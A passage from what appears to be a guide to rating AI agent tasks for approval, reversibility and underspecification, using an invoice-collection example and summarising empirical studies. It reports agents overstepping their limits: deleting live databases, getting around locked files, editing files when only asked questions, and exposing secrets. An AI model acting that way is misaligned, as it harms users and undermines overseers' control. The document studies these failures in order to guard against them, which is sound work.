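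One cause is the number of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user approved the action, but the request showed only the command, not its effect on the files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit.

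Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The agents' code may have improved over that time, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. This is some evidence for habit, but better code would also need fewer comments.

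A long approval time doesn't always mean a careful review. The median wait between a proposed change and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments declined. Yu and colleagues think the changes were probably waiting in a queue. A company that checks its logs should therefore measure the time from when the approver opens a request to when they answer it. Planted errors are an even better test, because they show directly whether the approver was reading.

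### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides much more evidence. It analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Anthropic's model Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

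Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. The low risk score for trading looks odd, but Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each point on the scale and treats the scores as comparisons between actions. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

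Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% would also overstate the share of mediated actions, because a person can be involved without being able to stop a particular call. However, some customers may have people review the results later, which Anthropic cannot see.

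Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and much of that work is easy to undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so every reminder in version B would qualify. The low overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for a company whose agent writes to customers all day.

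Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, but only 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanations are that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

The second explanation draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But Claude Code asks for approval by default,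 so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting they never wanted.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful, but they don't make the remaining actions mediated, because the agent chooses when to ask.

Anthropic, which sells these agents, argues against requiring a person to approve every action and says that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. The evidence on fatigue supports its case against approving every action. Relying on intervention suits coding better than invoices, because a person can stop a coding agent before anyone uses its work but cannot take back a letter that has been sent. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

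The study is also limited to one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data themselves. Long jobs with many calls count for more in the sample than short ones. The researchers could not tell real actions from tests, and they suspect that several of the riskiest groups were security exercises. They also looked at each of the 998,481 calls in isolation, so a harmless lookup and the email that leaked its result would appear as two unrelated events.

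### Rating the three versions

A simple three-level scale is enough to rate the directness of the invoice work. Directness is low if a person who can judge the effect must approve every effect outside the system, medium if only the larger effects need such approval, and high if none do. The efficacy levels below treat unassisted digital actions like physical ones.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
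|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for changing something | Drafts that a clerk reads | Mail; extensions | Mail, ledger, phone, referrals to a collector |
| Action classes | A1, A3 | A1, A7, A8 | A1, A2, A5 to A8 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Directness | Low | Medium | High |

Version A keeps its low rating only as long as the clerk reads the letters. Carefully reviewing a day's 100 letters takes more than three hours. If the log shows that the clerk now finishes them in 15 minutes, about nine seconds a letter, the letters are in effect going out unchecked. The company could test whether the clerk catches errors by planting a few drafts with a wrong amount and blocking them before they are sent.

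In version B, the AI sends reminders and grants small extensions directly, and only extensions above $500 need a clerk's approval. The clerk's check is more useful if the request shows the customer's name, the amount and the new due date rather than a ledger command.

Version C is direct on every channel unless the systems impose a check, such as a ledger that requires a second signature to change a due date. The rater should look for such checks, since the instruction doesn't mention any. The phone is the hardest channel to mediate, because a manager can approve a call in advance but not what the agent will say in it. If the company wants to add only one approval step, it would be better to add it to referrals to the collector than to letters, because a referral affects the customer more and there should be few enough referrals for someone to read each one properly.

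## Rating whether the effects can be undone

Suppose one kind of action in the invoice work earns the company $10 when the agent gets it right and costs $300 when the agent gets it wrong, and the agent is right 95% of the time. The expected value is 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $300 = −$5.50, so the company should not allow the action. If someone can undo a mistake for $20, the expected value rises to 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $20 = +$8.50. Being able to undo mistakes lowers the accuracy the agent needs for the company to break even from about 97% to about 67%.

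An undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. With these figures, the company breaks even if it undoes about 39% of the mistakes and pays the full $300 for the rest. Agents may do little to help people notice. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests of 13 agents on requests that could match more than one item. When the researchers made the action reversible, some agents went ahead more often, four of them by 21 to 44 percentage points in one set-up. In another set-up, 11 of the 12 agents that acted alerted the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

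### What waiting is worth

Economists worked on a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with a piece of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now or preserve it, and learns at the start of the second period what each use is worth. An owner who has preserved the land can still develop it, but one who has developed it cannot go back. The value of keeping the choice open is

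E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the owner can expect from choosing after learning, and the second is what the owner can expect from choosing now. The difference is never negative, and Fisher notes that it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

The same formula gives the value of checking an action before the agent takes it. If a clerk can find out whether the $10 action is right, the company acts only in the 95% of cases where it is and expects $9.50. Without the check, its best choice is to do nothing and get $0, so the check is worth up to $9.50. If the action can be undone for $20, acting unchecked already yields an expected $8.50, and the check is worth at most $1. A two-minute check by a clerk who costs $30 an hour also costs $1, so checking is well worth the money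 for the irreversible action but only breaks even for the reversible one.

Waiting has value only if it brings information that reduces the uncertainty, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed this information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. That assumption fails for much agent work. A company that holds back all its reminders will not learn how customers react to them, and it would learn more by sending 20. Some customers may also become unable to pay while it waits.

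The company will probably gain more from finding out whether a mistake really costs $300 than from refining the formula's estimate of the value of delay. The OECD found few estimates of how large that value is in practice, and in one study of forests in Costa Rica it mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

### Five classes of reversibility

Sunstein (2008) complains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility is poorly defined, because any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. A usable scale has to state what must be restorable and by whom. Waghmare and Sufi do this by sorting tool calls into five classes. The last column below applies these classes to the invoices.

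| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as no outside state has changed | Act | Look up a balance |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Write a draft |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Post a wrong ledger entry that a second entry can cancel |
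| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Grant an extension that only the customer can give up |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Send a reminder |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords and the availability of a service. If a call has several effects, it gets the class of the worst one. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

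R1 is the hardest class to justify because it lets the agent change things without asking. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acts must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change meets the first condition but may not meet the others.

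The third condition makes every disclosure R4. Deleting a message from a customer's inbox removes the text, but the customer may have read it. A rater who looks only at the message, the file or the database row will rate such actions too low. In the invoice work, correcting a wrong "unwilling to pay" note takes seconds, but the correction doesn't help a customer whose order a colleague has already refused because of the note.

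The boundary is less clear when a change automatically triggers a notice. If granting an extension makes the ledger send a confirmation email, Waghmare and Sufi rate the change to the ledger and treat the email as incidental. They admit that a reviewer who counts the email would reach a higher class. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) classify phone actions by how hard they are to reverse and, separately, by what the reversal leaves behind, such as the confirmation emails after a cancelled order. They refined the classification in workshops with 12 experts. A rater can use the second rating without adopting the whole scheme.

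Zhang and colleagues also found that reversibility changes with time. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message within two minutes of sending it, and cancelling an order is simple until it ships. A rating for such an action needs to include the time limit, because a two-minute undo is almost useless to a company that notices mistakes only at the end of the month.

### When an undo destroys later work

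Waghmare and Sufi tested whether familiar ways of undoing an action work. In one experiment they changed a text file, in some cases added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of removing the first change. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since the first change, so when there was a later edit, it kept both that edit and the first change. The third method merged the versions. It removed the first change and kept the later edit when the two were in different paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

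In their database test, the agent creates a table, someone adds a row to it, and the undo deletes both. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a check that compares the two states would report success despite the lost row.

Git, the program most software developers use to track the history of their code, gave a similar result. Its documented undo worked after an ordinary saved change. But once a colleague had saved another change on top, the undo, which steps back one change, removed the colleague's change from the latest version instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work could be recovered, though not by the undo. The undo also failed to restore the full earlier state when the agent had saved its change in the middle of merging two versions. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rated this tool R1 without any such condition.

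They also closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text in a rich-text editor. A single class for "close a tab" therefore can't be right for all of these cases.

These were small tests on invented files, chosen to check particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery fails at work, but we can use them to decide what to ask about the invoices. Restoring last night's copy of the ledger would remove a wrong due date, but also every payment the company has recorded since. Correcting only that date is safer, provided nobody has changed it in the meantime.

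Sometimes there is no copy to restore. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that in October 2026 an AI agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not the AI. A rater who had assumed a working backup would have given the deletion far too low a class. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation of the saved copy before the call. In their file tests, when the copy was unavailable, the class went back up to R4 and the edit did not go ahead.

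### How far to trust the labels

Raters can start from Waghmare and Sufi's published draft ratings of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 of the tools (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21%) in R4. By their ratings, more than half of the tools that change anything are therefore irreversible. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because Anthropic counted how often agents used tools rather than how many tools were available.

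Many tools already come with labels. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching the outside world, and its specification warns users not to rely on these labels unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi used the labels to assign tools to their classes, putting read-only tools in R0 and any other tools that reach outside in R4. Of the remaining tools, they put the destructive ones in R3 and the others in R1.

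They could compare 481 tools, and the two labels differed for 118. The developers' marks gave the higher class for 85 of these and the lower one for 33. All 13 tools the registry rates R2 were mismatches, because no combination of marks means "someone can make this good at a known cost". If the company required approval for R2 and above, the choice of label would change whether 61 tools needed it. Of these, 20 would need approval under the registry but not under the developers' marks, including ten that their developers call read-only and the registry calls irreversible. The registry is itself a draft, so a mismatch shows that a tool needs a closer look, but not which label is wrong.

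A review of the draft ratings suggests caution. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from all five classes, left two unrated for lack of evidence, and matched the registry's class for 75 of the other 148. This result doesn't measure agreement between raters, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. An AI system had also helped draft the registry. For comparison, two annotators of phone actions for Zhang and colleagues agreed on reversibility in 55.5% of cases. Sufi's sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools, so the match rate doesn't represent the whole registry. Weighting the classes by their actual size would raise it to roughly 74%.

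The review kept 28 of the 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4, but only one of the 31 labelled R1. It moved the other 30 upwards, five of them to R4. Across all levels, 67 of the 73 changes were upwards. Raters who find a tool labelled R1 should therefore check the three conditions themselves before they let an agent use it unasked.

In the test on recorded attacks described earlier, the guard built on these classes would have paused all 29 traceable attacks, 11 more than the simple read/write rule. All 11 came from one simulated workplace that used the chat program Slack. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, but in 18 of them Waghmare and Sufi could not tell which action caused the harm, so it is unknown whether the guard would have paused those attacks.

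The guard would still interrupt people often. Of 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, 651 contained at least one call that needed approval. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the requests from 1,904 to 1,087, but it would have paused only nine of the 29 attacks.

### A ratio and a graded score

Researchers were measuring reversibility before language models could use tools. In automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, Eysenbach and colleagues trained systems in 2017 to return to their starting state and to avoid states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalised a system for cutting itself off from states it could otherwise have reached. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues had a system learn the usual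 order of events and use it to estimate which actions it could not reverse. These learning methods need a lot of trial and error, which a company can't carry out on its customers, so the newer schemes rely on people to describe what each tool does.

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes. An action is reversible if another action exactly cancels it. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some further action leads to an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such action exists or it would take prohibitive resources. An action is "idempotent" if it changes nothing, such as reading a file. That name can mislead, since programmers also call an action idempotent when repeating it makes no further difference. Setting a due date to 1 March twice has the same result as setting it once, but it still changes the ledger.

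The idea of compensation comes from database researchers in the 1980s, who split long transactions into steps and paired each step with another that would make up for it. Compensating for an action does not restore the earlier state. A customer who cancels a ticket for a fee still loses the fee, and a customer who gets a letter and then a written apology for it has still read both. In the opening example, treating the $20 undo as free would put the action's value at $9.50 instead of $8.50. The error is larger when the repair is only partial.

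The reversibility ratio is the number of tools in the idempotent and reversible classes divided by the number of tools available for the task. Version A of the invoice work has two tools, one for looking up the ledger and one for drafting, so its ratio is 2/2 = 1. Version B adds sending letters and granting extensions, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Version C can look up, draft, edit the ledger, send, phone and refer debts to a collector. If editing the ledger counts as reversible, its ratio is 3/6 = 0.5, the same as version B's. Giving the agent six more lookup tools would raise it to 9/12 = 0.75 without making the task safer. The ratio also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. A ratio below 1 is a quick warning that a task contains steps nobody can fully reverse, but the ratio can't rank tasks like these.

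*Revisable by Design* examines what happens when people change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new wishes, no planning method can avoid having to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, nobody can fully meet the new wishes. The paper tests a method that goes back only as far as the first conflicting action. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting over (3.17), but discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. An agent that knew the final wishes from the start scored 3.79, well above both. The tools were simulated, and a real airline or customer might be less cooperative.

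*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1. An expert first records whether each tool has another tool that cancels its effects, cancels them only under certain conditions, or compensates for them at a loss. Tools that use something up permanently or have effects outside the system score 0. For the others, the score starts at the expert's confidence in the record and, if the effects can only be compensated for, is reduced by the share lost. For example, a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% give a score of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A plan for undoing several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

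Using the weakest step's score avoids the ratio's main fault, because harmless lookups cannot offset an irreversible action, however many there are. The score is less precise than its decimals suggest. It took only four values (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81) across 979 undo plans that the software accepted, so these are better read as four ordered classes than as measurements.

Kang and colleagues tried the software with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task success rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were worse on the shop tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. On those tasks, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

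Even the airline gains are doubtful evidence for the score. In a separate run, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the recorded ways of undoing things, so the software blocked almost every change. This version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full one, so the benefit may have come just from stopping weak models from acting. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that task success is a poor measure of harm prevented.

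The three schemes rate the reminder letter differently. *Revisable by Design* gives a sent email as an example of a compensable action, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The letter is R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, and would presumably score 0 under POLAR as an outside effect. The stricter view is the better default for customer letters, because the rater doesn't know beforehand which mistake the agent will make. A correction can fix a wrong amount, but it can't undo the disclosure of one customer's balance to a stranger.

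### Rating the three versions

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable or compensable actions | Drafts (R1) | Drafts (R1) | Drafts (R1); due dates in the ledger (R1 or R2) |
| Harder actions | None | Extensions (R3); reminders (R4) | Reminders, phone calls, referrals to a collector (R4) |
| Highest class | R1 | R4 | R4 |
| Reversibility ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the due date is R1 only if the ledger keeps the old value, the person correcting it has permission to restore it, and no customer has seen the new one. If customers can see their due dates online, one may see the new date within minutes. A referral is R4 because the collector learns who owes what and will still know it even if the company withdraws the case.

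Versions B and C end up in the same class, although most people would worry far more about version C. The class doesn't measure how much damage a mistake does, and Waghmare and Sufi say it should not replace a rating of severity. Suppose a reminder letter earns $10 when it is right and costs the company $5 in apologies when it goes to a customer who has already paid. At 95% accuracy, the letter is worth 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $5 = $9.25 on average, even though nobody can take it back. A wrong referral could easily cost $300 or more in lost business, which would make the action lose money, as in the opening example. The rater should therefore write down the highest class, the actions that fall in it, how many of them the agent can take in a day, and a rough cost for one mistake.

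The company can also improve the rating by changing the task. *Revisable by Design* suggests building tools that are reversible from the start and leaving the irreversible steps until late. In version C, the ledger could keep every old due date, and referrals could wait in a queue for a few days before they go to the collector. Payments will keep coming in during those days whether or not the agent has decided to refer a debt, so Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting applies. If the customer pays in the meantime, the company can drop the referral before the collector hears about the debt.

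## Rating how much the instructions leave to the AI

In version C of the invoice work, the whole instruction is "Cut overdue debt by 20% this quarter." The agent has to choose the means, such as letters, phone calls or a collector. It also has to work out the limits on side effects, such as whether it may change a due date or threaten to stop deliveries. Even the goal is unclear, because overdue debt falls both when customers pay and when the company forgives what they owe.

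A rater should record means, limits and end separately, because leaving them unspecified does different amounts of harm. Leaving the means open is often harmless and may be the reason for using an AI system. For example, someone who asks for a proof of a theorem can leave the whole method to the system because any valid proof will do. Open limits matter as soon as the agent can change something. If the end is open, an agent can respect every limit and still bring about the wrong result.

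Chan and colleagues' definition of underspecification covers only the means. They compare an AI system to someone who acts for another person but has different incentives and information. The comparison suggests why the rating should also cover limits. An employer can leave many limits unsaid because an employee knows them from law and custom, but a company can't assume that an AI agent will apply them.

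Chan and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for their definition of underspecification, but that paper uses the word in a different sense. There it means that the training data fit several models, which do equally well in testing but may behave differently in use. For example, two models might predict late payment equally well from past invoices, one by relying on a customer's size and the other on its location, but make different predictions for customers in a new region. This kind of underspecification exists before anyone gives the system a task, so someone rating instructions can set it aside. It does mean that two models with the same test scores may fill a gap in an instruction differently.

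### Goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents by the complexity of the goals they can pursue, which is easy to confuse with underspecification.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal | – |
| GC.1 | Pursue a single goal fairly directly | – |
| GC.2 | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
| GC.3 | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
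| GC.4 | Balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them difficult | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; a Waymo car |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate its own goals without bound and interpret underspecified objectives | – |

The scale describes what an agent can handle, while underspecification describes what an instruction leaves out. Adding a condition to an instruction leaves less unspecified, but it can also make the goal more complex, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider a goal more complex if the agent must achieve it without letting something else happen. A Waymo car's passenger names an exact destination and traffic law sets many of the limits, but the drive is still a GC.4 goal.

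Of the goal complexity levels, only GC.5 mentions underspecified objectives, and none of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile reaches it. But people also give underspecified objectives to agents below that level, and the agents act on them, so a low goal complexity level doesn't mean the instructions are clear.

### Products judged by their effects

A task that specifies an output can leave more open than one that specifies an outcome. "Write a report that persuades the board" specifies an output but leaves a great deal open, including which figures to leave out and how far to exaggerate, whereas "set the thermostat to 20 degrees" specifies an outcome and leaves almost nothing open. "Keep the office comfortable" also specifies an outcome, but it leaves more open than the thermostat instruction does.

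The rater can tell which kind of task the report is by asking whether the manager would accept an accurate and complete report that the board then voted down. If not, the task is outcome-specified, whatever its wording. The agent's tools still matter, since an agent that can only write the report has fewer ways to persuade the board than one that can also email its members.

Underspecification is therefore a poor basis for deciding which tasks to hand over freely and which to guard. On that basis, we would guard the proof, because its method is left open, and freely hand over "delete the customer database", because the instruction is clear. The rating measures only how much the agent has to decide, so the action channels and reversibility ratings are needed to estimate how much damage a bad decision could do.

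### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code. The versions differed only in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. Across five combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, the agent affected the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

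Vagueness about the object reduced the agents' performance the most. When the instruction named the object exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. This fell to 8.6% with the vaguest references, which could fit several objects. Vagueness about the action lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents took almost no account of what was at stake, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, so stronger models may do better.

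The share of runs in which the agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Agents asked more often as the object became less certain, but not consistently more often as the purpose became vaguer. Ji and colleagues think this is because an agent that sees four old branches can ask which one the user means, while an agent given a vague purpose has nothing definite to ask about.

Missing limits are harder to notice than missing goals. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, the background information or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Across 20,160 runs, agents completed 77.0% of the fully specified tasks but only 13.8% of those without a goal. Without the constraints, they completed 77.5% but stayed within the intended limits in 4.7% of runs. The researchers had not shown the agents these limits, so the 4.7% measures how often agents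 kept to them without being told, not how often they obeyed instructions. One combination of model and software exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs without the constraints, compared with one of 141 with full instructions.

Letting agents ask questions would not have helped much here, because they rarely asked any. Huang and colleagues estimated that compliance would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4% if every question had led to complete instructions.

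Stating the limits helps more. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared 76 pairs of instructions that differed only in whether they said what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, removing that statement raised the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder and it deleted the only copy of the login details for a live system. These pairs probably overstate the usual effect, since the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied other features.

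The surrounding software made more of a difference in that larger set. Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. A rating based only on the instruction would not reflect this difference.

Agents sometimes mistake a question for an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only questions, such as why some code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files anyway in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. But people can disagree about what counts as an unrequested step. A person who checked ten of these sessions disagreed with the AI judge on three, because the agent had edited only comments or documentation.

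In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the agent needed to edit a file that someone had locked. The three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they treated it as a fault. When the researchers added a written rule against editing locked files, two models never tried to get around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

### When agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On one set of tasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 solved at least once in three attempts fell from 100% to 47%, then recovered to 78% when the model could ask questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on a set of coding tasks, while GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on a set of tool-use tasks.

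A company can influence how often a model asks about unclear instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions said the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, but only 124 when they described a busy executive. The company can also ask the model what is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but seldom pointed out the ambiguity when asked to answer it. A company could therefore have an invoice agent list the unclear points in its instructions before it starts work.

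### How much damage the gaps do

Many unrequested steps are only a nuisance. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created unwanted test scripts and drafts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Changes to unrelated files are more worrying, and they occurred in up to 21.5% of runs on file management tasks. On Lim and Neo's 1-to-10 scale for overstepping, about 70% of sessions scored 1.

Serious damage depends more on what the agent can reach. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues or reassigning work, but in 59.8% on tasks that control live software and its traffic. There, a setting that looks local can affect everyone who uses the system. They also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provided a system that car rental businesses relied on. An agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live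 database and its backups. The user had meant the agent to work only on the test system, but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

A limit can also disappear after the work has started. Agents on long tasks replace their record of earlier steps with a summary to save space. In one test in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), the user told an agent sorting a mailbox not to delete any message and to wait for confirmation. The summary omitted this rule, and the agent deleted three messages. The invoice backlog takes 40 working days, so the company should repeat the limits to the agent each day.

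### Counting the decisions that need an answer

A practical way to rate underspecification is to count the decisions that the instructions leave to the agent but that the person who set the task would want to be asked about.

1. Take the list of actions the agent can perform and write down the choices each one involves, such as which customer, how much and when. Add any doubts about what counts as success.
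2. Cross off every choice that the instruction, a policy the agent can read or a technical block already settles.
3. Ask the person who set the task which of the remaining choices they would want to make themselves, and count those.

A vague phrase such as "a reasonable extension" still leaves the decision to the AI. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, although in Huang and colleagues' tests, omitting the information did more harm than stating it vaguely.

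If the list is long, Pu and colleagues' scoring can put it in order. They give each piece of information a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and for guessability (whether the agent could infer it), and calculate

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

Whether the invoice agent may change due dates is a critical question, and the agent can't infer the answer from its files, so the question's priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Whether it may send a reminder about a disputed invoice is just as critical, but the agent might be able to guess the answer from earlier correspondence, so the priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The rater should judge guessability by what the agent can read, not by how clever the model is, so that the task's rating doesn't change with every new model.

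Pu and colleagues also checked the gaps in their altered tasks by running agents on them. Of 233 altered office tasks, agents failed 146 in every attempt, got varying results on 54, and succeeded in the same way each time on 15. The other 18 had turned into different tasks. A company could run its agent several times on a copy of the ledger and see where the agent's choices differ. Identical results are weaker evidence that the instructions have no gaps, because the agent might move the due dates every time.

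The count has several problems. "Whom to phone" can count as one decision or as 4,000, so raters should count kinds of decisions and note separately how often each comes up. People also can't list a choice they have never thought of. Starting from the agent's actions helps, since a manager who sees "edit the ledger" on the list may think of the due dates. People in the same company also want to be asked about different things. A sales manager may insist on deciding whether a large customer goes to a collector, while the finance manager is happy to leave it to the agent. The count includes only what the person who set the task wants, so it leaves out the customer, who would probably like a say too.

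### Rating the three versions

On a simple scale, underspecification is low if the instructions leave only the means open, medium if they also leave important limits open, and high if they leave the goal itself open. One manager might arrive at the counts below.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Wording of the drafts | Wording and timing of the letters | Any mix of letters, calls, ledger changes and referrals |
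| Limits | Little left open, as the agent can only draft | Disputed invoices; who gets an extension, for how long and how often | Due dates, discounts, threats, and whom to refer and when |
| End | Fixed | Fixed | Which invoices count, and whether forgiven debt does |
| Decisions to ask about | 0 or 1 | 4 | At least 7 |
| Underspecification | Low | Medium | High |

A one-page policy on disputes and extensions could lower version B's rating to low. Version C needs a new instruction, such as "By 30 September, collect 20% of the debt that was overdue on 1 July, counting only money received in the bank. Do not change due dates, offer discounts or refer a debt without approval." This sets a definite goal and closes the most dangerous gaps, but the agent still has to decide what to say on the phone, so the rating falls to medium. The task is still outcome-specified, and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's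 reasoning the added constraints make its goal more complex.

The new wording doesn't change what the agent is able to do. Since Kimi K3 sometimes broke a written rule about locked files, the company should also remove the agent's permission to edit due dates.

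## Rating how long it takes to learn whether the task went well

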